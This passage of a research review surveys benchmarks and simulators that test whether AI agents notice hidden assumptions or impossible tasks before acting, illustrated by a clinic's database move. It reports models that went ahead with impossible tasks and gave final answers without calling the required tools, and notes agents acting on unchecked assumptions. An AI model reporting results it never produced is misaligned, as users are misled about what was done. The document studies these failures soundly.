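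This doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because a fourth model might find another way. Cheng and colleagues had two people check 283 of the 1,036 tasks, who confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. In 8 of the 15 exceptions, another tool could do the job, as when FeasiGen removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two others, the request already contained the information that the removed tool would have looked up. The guarantee also depends on the fixed list of tools, since an agent that can install new software may be able to replace whatever the experimenter removes.

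The test was easier than most real work because the instructions told the model to decide whether it could complete the task before starting, to reply "STOP" and name the missing tool if it couldn't, and not to fill the gap from its own knowledge. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models in the main comparison, went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, averaged over four sets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went ahead with 54.6%, and the small Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. On a set of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, all nine models went ahead with at least 25% of the impossible tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the worst, with 99%. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

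The models' behaviour after a miss is more worrying than the miss itself. Cheng and colleagues read 100 of the cases in which a model had gone ahead, and in 91 of them the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect the models had memorised answers to these public test sets. However, their count of tasks "successfully" completed without the missing tool equals the number of tasks on which the models went ahead, so it doesn't show how many of the answers were right.

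Either way, the model received no error it could read and respond to. A missing tool should cause an immediate failure, but if the agent reports a result anyway, the failure becomes latent. At the clinic, an agent with no command for copying files might say that the file is on the new server.

Other models spent a long time looking for a workaround. Going ahead used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. The largest Llama 3.1 model tended to offer partial answers or suggestions instead of refusing, and went ahead more often than a smaller version. The largest Qwen3.5 model, when allowed to reason at length, sometimes listed outside services the user could try. This counted as going ahead, although a user might find it more helpful than a bare refusal.

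Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced how often models went ahead with impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead with 57.8% of them when it worked alone, but when it only planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plans, the pair went ahead with 2.6%. Changing the executor made little difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from having to list what a task requires before using any tool.

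That explanation is plausible and fits the account of absences above. But they ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Until someone tests the same pairs on solvable tasks, we won't know whether the 2.6% reflects better judgement or a greater readiness to refuse.

### How often models refuse solvable tasks

The models in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues declared the task impossible in only 1 of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, and 32 of their 33 claims of impossibility were right. Such a claim from one of these models is therefore strong evidence that the task is impossible. A model's decision to go ahead is almost no evidence that the task is possible, because impossible tasks made up 18.6% of the attempts in which the model went ahead, compared with a fifth of all attempts.

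Sun and colleagues also found that models rarely gave up. In their 300 tasks, a tool returned an error but the model had an equivalent tool with a different name. No model refused more than 2% of the time. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the equivalent tool in 76% to 78% of cases. GPT-4o did so in only 42%, and when it didn't, it usually chose some other tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24% of cases.

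o3 sometimes declared solvable block-stacking tasks impossible, and solved only 60% to 80% of the scenarios in each solvable category. Jobs and colleagues don't report how many of its failures were false refusals. Cheng and colleagues report how often each model succeeded on the original tasks, but don't separate refusals from other failures. The false-alarm rate is therefore unclear in the studies with the lowest miss rates.

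### Hidden obstacles that leave a way through

Most real obstacles call for a different plan rather than a refusal. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find one, using 307 household tasks that remain solvable. The model is told about each constraint only after it proposes a plan that breaks it. For example, it might propose ironing a suit and be told that there is no iron, then propose another tool and be told that the user worries about anything very hot. GPT-5 reached an acceptable plan in 68% of tasks, while eight of the ten models tested did so in under 45%.

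Some failures came from forgetting constraints rather than failing to guess them. On average, 18% of tasks ended early because the model made two proposals in a row that broke constraints already disclosed to it and revealed no new ones. A critic that names a hidden assumption therefore solves only part of the problem, because the planner must also account for that assumption in later revisions.

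Extra tools can cause problems, just as missing ones can. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten irrelevant tools to solvable tasks, the share of plans that were entirely correct fell from 77% to 55% for GPT-5 and from 79% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their judge counted any use of an irrelevant tool as an error, so part of the drop may come from unnecessary steps that would have done no harm.

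Irrelevant tools had much less effect when the models only had to predict the next one to three actions instead of a whole plan. All twelve models also did better on these short predictions, and weak planners improved the most. GPT-4o was right on 58% of short predictions and 20% of whole plans, compared with 77% and 75% for GPT-5. This seems to conflict with the result of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, whose models did worse when they acted step by step. However, Sun and colleagues gave the models a correct record of all earlier steps, whereas an agent that really acts has to continue from its own mistakes.

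Sun and colleagues also tested whether criticising a plan improves the results when an agent carries it out. Three models drafted plans for 400 tasks in two simulated environments. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each draft, and the model that wrote it revised it once.

| Environment | Model | Plans judged correct, draft → revised | Score when carried out, draft → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (out of 100) | GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
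| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| τ²-bench (out of 1) | GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

The judge's ratings of the plans improved far more than the agents' performance with them. Agents may have recovered from many of the faults in the drafts without help, or the revised plans may have satisfied the judge without becoming more useful. Unlike a critic of a real plan, this critic could also see either a correct sequence of actions or the conditions a correct run would meet, although it was told not to reveal them. The gains in the last column are therefore probably close to the most that one round of this kind of criticism would achieve with these models.

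### Labelling assumptions instead of removing them

Experimenters can also leave a task intact and list what the user expects but doesn't say, as Sirdeshmukh and Wetter do in 205 scenarios. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, but doesn't tell it to spare active projects and files without a backup. The agent can find out what it needs to know by looking at the simulated device, and it passes only if it meets every expectation on the list.

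The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, scored 48% on scenarios that required care about irreversible harm, 48% on privacy, 51% on the user's wider circumstances and 42% on accessibility. To see why models fail, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs that met some but not all of the expectations. Agents often acted on what they knew at the start, without checking things like calendar conflicts, and they changed settings without asking whether the change should be temporary. The missing facts were available in these runs, so the agents failed because they didn't look for them, not because they reasoned badly.

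The scenarios exaggerate the problem in two ways. The researchers discarded any scenario that all the leading models passed, so the scores don't show how often a typical request goes wrong. The agents also couldn't ask the user a question, as a careful assistant often would before deleting files.

HiddenLens, the tool by Singh and colleagues, writes a question for each assumption it proposes, with three to five possible answers for a human analyst to choose from. It scored 0.79 on F1, which combines the share of listed assumptions found with the share of proposals that were correct. A language model with a plain prompt scored 0.62, and a list of vague keywords scored 0.46.

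The improvement over the keywords shows that a language model can spell out what a vague word might hide. It is weaker evidence that a model can find assumptions that no word in the text signals, because many of the listed assumptions are readings of vague words, such as that "quickly" means within 200 milliseconds. By the researchers' own definition, these are cases of vagueness rather than absence. For the clinic, the question format is more useful than the detector, because once somebody has thought to ask "Does anyone add appointments while the booking page is offline?", answering takes a minute.

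### Planted obstacles and real ones

An experimenter can plant only obstacles that somebody has thought of, and a judge must be able to score the result. These tests therefore tend to use gaps that show up in the request or the list of tools. The model can find such gaps by comparing what it needs with what it has. At the clinic, for example, it could notice if it had no command for copying files. But it couldn't discover this way that the "test" credentials lead to the live tables, because nothing on the list is missing.

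The tests also treat refusal as the right answer, but none of the clinic's six hidden assumptions would make the move impossible if it were false. If the new server is too small, the clinic can use a larger one, and if the phone desk works all weekend, somebody can copy its bookings later. A model that is good at refusing impossible tasks might still approve this plan, because the task itself is reasonable.

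A closer test would use two copies of the clinic with the same plan. The "test" credentials would connect to a test system in one copy and to the live tables in the other. A checker that sees only the plan gets the same text both times, so if it gives the same verdict both times, "sound" or "faulty", it will be wrong about one copy. Its best reply is to recommend checking where the credentials lead before step 3, but a test that scores only refusals would give it no credit for that.

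## Simulating a plan step by step

A checker that reads only the plan can't distinguish between two clinics that have the same plan but different "test" credentials. A simulator might, because it starts from a description of one particular clinic. If that description records that the "test" credentials open the live tables, the appointments disappear at step 3 of the simulation. The simulation won't show this loss if the description is wrong about what the credentials open.

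### What a simulator can get wrong

A simulator made of hand-written rules works like a validator, so it doesn't account for anything its rules leave out, such as the phone desk. Some rules may also be wrong. But people can read and correct the rules, and each correction then applies to every later plan.

A language model can predict the next state without being given written rules. For example, it may have learned in training that reminder services keep a record of sent texts. But it fills gaps with plausible details, so it can be wrong about both the starting state and the rules. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) includes a tool-simulation prompt that calls for "concrete, specific data". If an agent queried such a simulator for the disk space on the clinic's new server, it would probably get a figure even if nobody had measured the disk. *Agentic World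 Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the state of a realistic system may be too large for a prompt, so a fixed selection of facts can omit the one that decides the outcome.

The third option is a copy of the real environment, such as a duplicate of the old server on a spare machine. The copy runs real software, so the export command would reject a compression option that its version lacks. Errors come from differences between the copy and the original. For example, the copy receives no phone bookings, and the spare machine may have a bigger disk. Somebody also has to disconnect the copy from the text-message service so that the simulation doesn't text real patients, but the simulation may then fail to show that the plan would send them reminders twice.

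Some simulators combine these approaches. In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the rules of a video game as a program, using recordings of play and notes about the game. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game, 48.7% of the program's predictions of where the player's chosen action would lead were exactly right, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests code copies of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark against 50 recorded uses of the real ones. The paper warns that a copy with the right rules may still fail because its starting state lacks something the real system contains, such as a particular user's ID.

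### A kitchen with rules for hidden damage

SIMMER, the cooking benchmark by Lu and colleagues, uses hand-written rules to test several planning methods on the same 100 tasks. The researchers collected recipes from two how-to websites, had GPT-5.4 draft definitions of the actions and objects, and corrected the drafts by hand. The final set covers 77 actions and 262 objects. A model receives the goal and the definitions, then writes a complete plan. The average task takes about 27 actions.

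A program called the executor works through the plan and records every object's state and location. It checks each action's preconditions, so grabbing an egg while already holding a bowl counts as an immediate failure. It continues after a failure, so one plan can have several. After the last step, it checks the food and appliances for damage it has not already reported.

Detecting the hazard in the raw-chicken example requires both stages. When the agent slices raw chicken on a board, the executor marks the board as contaminated. When the agent later puts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board, the executor marks the vegetables as contaminated too. Neither action breaks a precondition, so the plan continues. If the agent serves the vegetables uncooked, the final check records a latent failure.

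The final check in effect adds unstated conditions to every goal. A cook who asks for a salad, for example, also wants it free of raw chicken juice. In the executor's published pseudocode, the check covers contaminated, uncooked and unwashed food, and appliances left on. It doesn't cover a cake that turns out flat because it has no baking powder, one of Lu and colleagues' examples of a latent failure, so SIMMER's counts are probably too low.

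Even so, most plans failed. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17 flawless plans out of 100. For each of the six models, 29 to 56 plans out of 100 contained latent failures, and GPT-5.4 had the most. In one GPT-5.4 plan, the agent handled raw bacon, touched the bread with unwashed hands and left the stove on.

Lu and colleagues then compared ways of helping GPT-5.4. The middle three columns give the average number of failures per plan.

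| Method | Immediate | Latent | Total | Flawless plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 1.75 | 1.11 | 2.86 | 13% |
| Examples of latent failures in the prompt | 1.06 | 0.64 | 1.70 | 32% |
| Self-critique | 1.22 | 0.40 | 1.62 | 35% |
| Step-by-step foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 54% |
| Live feedback (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 2.04 | 10% |

Two more elaborate methods failed almost completely. One had the language model translate each task into formal rules for a conventional planner, and produced no plan for any of the 100 tasks. The other, called RAP, searched through future states that the model predicted, but its plans stopped after two or three steps.

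### Why live feedback made latent failures more common

In the live-feedback method, ReAct, the agent chooses one action, sees how it changes the kitchen and then chooses the next. This nearly eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, and irreversible ones from 0.55 to 0.76. Inner Monologue, another live-feedback method, had a similar result, with 0.28 immediate and 1.91 latent failures.

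Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback contained no sign of latent failures, and that the extra actions agents took to recover from errors created more chances for such failures. They don't report combining live feedback with a list of hazards to watch for, which might have reduced both kinds of failure.

### Does foresight beat self-critique?

The step-by-step method, which Lu and colleagues call counterfactual foresight simulation, is a longer prompt. Before writing each action, the model has to work out the current state, check the preconditions, predict the effects and look for hazards. If it finds a problem, it changes the action before continuing. In self-critique, the model writes the whole plan first and then corrects it once, using a checklist.

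The researchers split the foresight prompt in two to see which part helped. Having the model track the state of the kitchen, without looking for hazards, cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures almost unchanged (1.11 before, 1.13 after). Telling it what kind of damage to look for, without having it track the state, cut latent failures from 1.11 to 0.55 but immediate failures only from 1.75 to 1.57.

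Lu and colleagues conclude that foresight works substantially better than self-critique. Their results support this for the total number of failures but are mixed for latent failures.

| Model | Plans out of 100 with a latent failure: unaided | Self-critique | Foresight | Immediate failures per plan: self-critique | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 14 | 17 | 1.22 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 20 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
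| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 29 | 24 | 2.27 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 42 | 35 | 5.50 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 46 | 43 | 5.72 | 4.38 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 | 39 | 37 | 4.37 | 4.12 |

For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, self-critique left latent failures in three or four fewer plans per hundred than foresight did, a difference that could easily be chance. The two methods tied on plans with irreversible failures. Still, nearly all of foresight's advantage for these two models came from reducing immediate failures, which an agent can often fix as it works. For the other four models, foresight did better on both latent and irreversible failures.

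Two of the six models were also set to reason more when they used foresight. GPT-5.4 went from low to high reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only with foresight. Some of their improvement may therefore come from thinking longer. The other four models, including DeepSeek, kept the same settings, so DeepSeek's drop from 6.54 to 2.89 failures per plan is better evidence that the method itself helps.

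The layout of the published results can also wrongly suggest that self-critique and foresight included the examples of latent failures, because their rows begin with a plus sign and come directly below the row for prompts with those examples. The prompts in the appendix show that both methods build on the unaided prompt. The fall from 1.70 failures to 0.81 therefore doesn't measure what foresight adds to the examples.

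Finally, both prompts name the hazards that the executor looks for. The self-critique checklist covers raw meat, unwashed vegetables and heat sources left on, and the foresight prompt uses a shared cutting board as an example. The experiment shows that strong models can apply a list of hazards to a plan of about 27 actions, but it does not show that they can write the list. To write an equivalent prompt for the clinic, someone would already have to have noticed the plan's hidden assumption that no one will add appointments during the copy.

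### How accurately language models predict one step

Most real systems have no hand-written executor, so a language model has to predict what an action will do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, is the largest test of such predictions. The team recorded agents working in real environments, including command lines, web searches, phone apps and software tools, then asked other models to predict the response to an action given everything up to that point. A judge model compared each of 2,170 predictions with the real response and scored its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

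The best model, which the team trained for this purpose, scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The best score on web searches was 37.8, since the answer depends on pages that the simulator can't see. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities. These scores are for single steps, so they don't reflect how errors could build up over a whole plan.

They also leave out the errors that matter most for hidden assumptions. The judge does not penalize plausible wrong guesses about anything that was in the environment beforehand, such as installed software versions. This is reasonable, because the simulator has no access to those facts. But step 4 of the clinic's plan depends on the installed version of the export command. A simulator could guess the wrong version, predict a successful export and lose no points.

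Simulators do much better when they have the relevant facts. In *SynthTools* (2025), a language model simulated 20 tools whose behaviour a program defined exactly, and the model and program started from the same state. The model's response matched the program's in 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches concerned the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's login before or after the other inputs. The tools were probably simpler than those in the Qwen Team's test, so better information probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two results. But the Qwen Team also found that the need for a detailed starting state was the main bottleneck when they used their simulator to train agents.

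Models trained as simulators do much better than models that are only prompted, which *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, describes as one of the field's most consistent findings. The training data needs to include failures, because a simulator trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs (*MLE-World*, 2026).

### When the planner simulates its own plan

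The easiest simulator to use is the model that wrote the plan. Let ŝ₀ be the model's estimate of the starting state and γ̂ its estimate of the effects of actions. The model proposes a plan because following γ̂ from ŝ₀ leads to the goal. If it then simulates the plan, it follows γ̂ from ŝ₀ again and should reach the goal again. The simulation therefore cannot show whether the real starting state differs from ŝ₀.

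In practice, language models aren't this consistent, so simulation can still help. It can reveal that the planner lost track of something, as in SIMMER, where state tracking more than halved immediate failures. It may also bring up knowledge the model has but didn't use, such as how bacteria spread, particularly when the model is prompted to consider hazards. It can't correct a false belief.

In an example from the Qwen Team, an agent was setting up a mailing list on the Postfix mail server, which kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Postfix checks whether a recipient exists before it chooses a delivery route, but the agent believed the reverse and predicted that a new routing rule would solve the problem. It kept adjusting the routing until it ran out of time, and simulating its plan would only have confirmed the mistake. After training to predict how environments respond, the model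 got the order right and completed the task. The researchers also checked the predictions in the agent's reasoning on such tasks and found that 69.9% were right before the training and 78.3% after it.

A simulator can also include all the rules and still leave out what other people do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that take effect at the same moment. GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole next board correctly 40.5% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 7.5% of the time when given one player's. Because a single misplaced army makes a whole board wrong, the researchers also scored each piece. On that measure, GPT-6-Sol scored 96.3 with everyone's orders and 83.3 with one player's, barely more than the 81.5 for assuming that nothing moves.

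Ni and colleagues then let an agent play whole games inside the simulators and replayed its moves in the real game engine. When the simulators had to guess the other players' orders, the agent succeeded more often in most of them, including GPT-6-Sol, than when it played in the engine. When replayed in the engine, those plans succeeded far less often than plans made there. The clinic's phone desk resembles one of the other players because it acts during the move and its actions don't appear in the plan.

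Choosing among several plans made the overconfidence worse. A small trained simulator picked the best of up to ten possible moves. With more moves to choose from, the predicted gain kept rising, but the real gain hardly changed when the simulator didn't have the other players' orders. This is probably because, as with the diamond in the vault, searching for the best predicted result favours plans whose faults the prediction doesn't show. When the simulator had the other players' orders, more choice brought real gains. Calling to ask who works this weekend may therefore improve the clinic's simulation more than a better model would.

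Training a planner on the real results of actions can correct false beliefs. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a model predicts the result of an action and earns a reward if the prediction is close enough to the real result. This training raised success on simulated household tasks from 13.0% to 32.6%, and on customer-service tasks from 31.9% to 38.8%, with no reward for completing tasks. A model can learn how tools usually behave this way, but not where this clinic keeps its records unless the training took place there. The reward also depends mainly on whether the predicted and real results have similar meanings as text, so it may treat "41 GB free" and "2 GB free" as nearly the same.

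Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Agent-Editing World Model*, 2026) question whether agents should predict tool responses at all. They argue that a prediction adds little when the agent can call the real tool, and may add invented evidence to the agent's record of its work. They also found that agents tend to treat unsupported assumptions as facts and base later steps on them. This is a good argument for measuring the new server's disk instead of simulating it. It doesn't help with step 10, because the agent can't get real feedback on wiping the old server without actually doing it.

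### Agents that can choose to simulate

An accurate simulator is useful only if agents consult it and learn from its predictions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models simulate an action before taking it. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding a way through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes onto targets. The simulator was a clone of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

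| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved, and by so little that it may be due to chance. Six of the other seven did worse. When the researchers required a simulation before every action, average success fell on all four tasks. Agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress.

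Part of the drop may come from the rules of the test. In the published procedure, a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real one does. Agents that simulated more also succeeded less often, but they may have simulated more because the task was harder. The newest of these models, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so current models may use a simulator better.

Qian and colleagues found another problem when the models used a video generator as the simulator to answer questions about images. The models mostly used it to confirm a guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible picture that matched it, and the model became more confident in its mistake. The researchers suggest that agents should instead simulate several possibilities and see which best fits the evidence. At the clinic, that would mean simulating step 3 once with credentials that open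 the test system and once with credentials that open the live tables. The results would differ so much that somebody would probably check the credentials.

### Emulated tools, from ToolEmu onwards

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a language model to simulate an agent's tools, so researchers could see what the agent would do without giving it access to a real bank account or file system. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the test requests were harmless but left out important details, and the risk was that the agent would act on an unwarranted assumption. In adversarial mode, the emulator had information about what each request left out, and it set up a situation in which the agent was likely to go wrong.

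This avoids part of the problem with imagined states, because the emulator only needs to show what happens if the assumption is false, not guess the real situation. The Qwen Team's simulator can do the same when instructed to. In one of the team's examples, the prompt specifies a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, so a large software package downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. The same instruction would expose the weakness in step 5 of the clinic's plan, but someone has to think of disk space first. In ToolEmu, the description of each test case supplied this kind of detail.

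*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu used GPT-4 to emulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. Each test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real test environment. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it identified to be real risks. The survey calls the remaining 31.2% a false positive rate, although that term normally means the share of safe behaviour that is wrongly flagged. Neither percentage measures how many real risks the emulator missed.

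The main criticism of ToolEmu is that a model makes up the tools' responses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) raises this objection and instead grades the actions recorded in an existing set of security tests. SafeToolBench, a 2025 benchmark covered in the same survey as ToolEmu, also avoids emulated responses, by judging the plan before any tool runs. The checker built for it caught 83% of the risky cases among 1,200 adversarial instructions. Those instructions were written to cause harm, so the result is weak evidence of how well the checker would catch a false assumption in a plan made in good faith.

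More recently, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) described OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI has a new model write the next reply in real conversations from an earlier model, and uses the replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a type of misbehaviour that they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found in 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

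Williams and colleagues describe simulating realistic tool responses as a central challenge, because the responses can depend on the state of outside systems. They report promising results from simulated tools, even for agents used inside OpenAI. Records of real use can also contain facts that both the planner and the simulator would miss. For example, a log of the old database would show the phone desk adding appointments on a Saturday night.

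## Forecasts compared with what happened

OpenAI could score its predictions of misbehaviour because it later counted how often the released model misbehaved. Plans can be tested the same way if someone records a judgement of each plan and someone else carries it out, since the result shows whether the judgement was right. This avoids a weakness of many experiments with critics and simulators, which rely on a second model to decide whether the first one judged well.

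Most of these studies use machine-learning programs or research proposals because a training run produces a numerical result, can be repeated hundreds of times, and harms nobody if it fails. A plan to move a clinic's database is harder to study this way, because the clinic would not repeat the move hundreds of times and a failure could lose appointments.

### Which program will score higher?

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected programs that two AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning contests, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying birds from recordings. The programs had already run, so the researchers knew their scores. They matched 895 programs with others for the same contest to make 18,438 pairs, then asked models which program in each pair had scored higher. DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, was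 right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The models received the code, a description of the task and a report on the data. To produce the report, GPT-5.1 wrote a script that measured the data, a person checked the script's output for errors, and GPT-5.1 turned the numbers into advice. In one report, for example, the advice was that accuracy would be a poor measure of success because only 8.5% of cases were positive. On a smaller set of pairs, DeepSeek was right 56.7% of the time with the code alone, 61.3% with the report, and 56.8% with irrelevant information in place of the report. The improvement therefore came from facts about the particular data.

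The researchers also asked for the best program out of a longer list.

| Programs in the list | Best one picked | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 20.0% |

Accuracy fell to 31.1% as the list grew, but the chance of guessing correctly also fell, and the model's lead over guessing stayed at 10 or 11 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues describe the fall as a failure to rank consistently, but the model's judgement was about equally weak at every length. Anyone who used the model to choose one program out of five would discard the best one more than two times in three.

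Real runs are an imperfect standard. An agent usually tests its program on data it has set aside, and the contest then scores the program on hidden data. The agents' own test scores picked the eventual winner of a pair only 72.2% of the time. A prediction that takes seconds gave about half as much improvement over guessing as a run of several hours. A program that finishes, scores well on the agent's own test and then does badly on the hidden data is an example of a latent failure, because running it didn't reveal the problem.

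### Using predictions to save runs

Zheng and colleagues built their predictor into an agent called ForeAgent. A conventional agent improves a program by writing a new version, running it and learning from the result. ForeAgent writes ten versions, has the model compare them in pairs with a confidence threshold of 0.7, and runs only the winner. On five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit, it reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time and considered 3.2 times as many programs as a conventional agent. The share of human contestants it beat was also 6% higher.

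A predictor that is wrong nearly four times in ten can save this much because its errors do little harm. If ForeAgent discards the best of ten versions, it loses one possible improvement. It still runs the version it chooses, so it tests a bad program that the predictor ranked highly before building on it.

*MLE-World* describes a model that predicts what a program will print when it runs, including any error message and the final score. The model has 4 billion parameters and learned from about 497,000 recorded runs, 59% of which crashed or ran out of time. On 1,700 new programs for the 17 tasks in its training data, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for a much larger DeepSeek model without this training. On three tasks left out of the training, the figures were 53.3% and 42.1%, so much of the smaller model's advantage comes from experience with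 the tasks it trained on.

The predictor's errors depend on what its input shows. It predicted every syntax error, because these are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, because it had to estimate running time from the size of the model and the data. Its input also includes a list of the installed software versions, the kind of information that step 4 of the clinic's plan depends on.

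After the agent chooses a program, a gate determines whether to run it or rely on the model's prediction. The gate always runs a program predicted to set a new best score, because the agent's final submission must be one that has actually worked. It never runs a program predicted to time out. Any other program runs only if the model's confidence in its prediction is below a threshold. The threshold is 50% for predicted successes, while for predicted crashes it is 56% or 83%, depending on how the agent searches. The crash threshold is higher because a faulty program usually crashes within seconds and gives an exact error message, whereas a successful one may train for hours.

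The gate saved 30% to 40% of the time spent on real runs. Across five search methods, the agent's average position on the contest leaderboards changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 percentile points, so the savings did not noticeably harm the results. In a separate test of one search method, the gate used 19% less running time than skipping runs at random and reached a similar final result, so the confidence score accounted for some of the savings.

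The clinic couldn't copy this gate directly, because running a doubtful step 3 could empty the live tables, while running a doubtful program wastes only a few seconds of computing. For the clinic, low confidence should lead to a question, such as where the "test" credentials connect, rather than a real run.

### Forecasts during the work

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents to make a forecast before every action. The agent predicts whether the next test will pass and whether the command will finish without an error, then marks the forecast "trust" or "abstain". The real result shows whether the forecast was right.

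The training rewards the agent for knowing when to trust itself. Suppose a correct trusted forecast earns r points and the target accuracy is q. A wrong trusted forecast then costs rq/(1 − q). If the forecast has a chance p of being right, the expected reward for trusting it is

r(p − q)/(1 − q),

which is positive only when p is greater than q. With a target of 80%, for example, one wrong forecast cancels four right ones. Abstaining costs a small fixed amount, so the agent can't avoid the problem by never committing itself.

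During training, the largest agent's accuracy in forecasting test results rose from 44% to 69%. Part of this gain may have come from the agent getting better at the work, because a test that usually passes is easier to predict.

ANTE doesn't skip any runs, unlike the gate in MLE-World. When the agent abstains or expects a test to fail, it can write three alternative actions and carry out the one with the best forecast. On a benchmark of real software bugs, an agent trained the same way but without forecasts fixed 51.0%. The forecasting agent fixed 57.2%, or 57.8% with alternatives. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to forecast rather than from using the forecasts to choose between actions. The smaller agents gained somewhat more from the alternatives, 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points.

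### What carrying out research ideas revealed

A research proposal resembles the clinic's plan more than a finished program does, because people must fill in many details before carrying it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. Each researcher chose a topic and received an idea at random, without knowing its source. They spent an average of 103 hours each and could change details of the experiment but not the method.

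Experts had scored all the ideas beforehand. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

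The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them. Afterwards, they scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. However, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Early scores were also a poor guide to individual ideas, because in most cases they were only weakly correlated with later scores.

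Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that one method barely improved on a simpler prompt, that another needed a lot of computing, and that a third project had compared its method only with the simplest alternatives. The first group had almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons and heavy computing needs, although an attentive reader could have asked about both.

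Six of the AI ideas also assumed that the researcher could recruit people to judge the results. One called for native speakers of several languages and experts on their cultures, which was a major reason the early reviewers liked it. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the method worked. The proposal mentioned the native speakers but did not state the assumption that someone could find and pay them within three months. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

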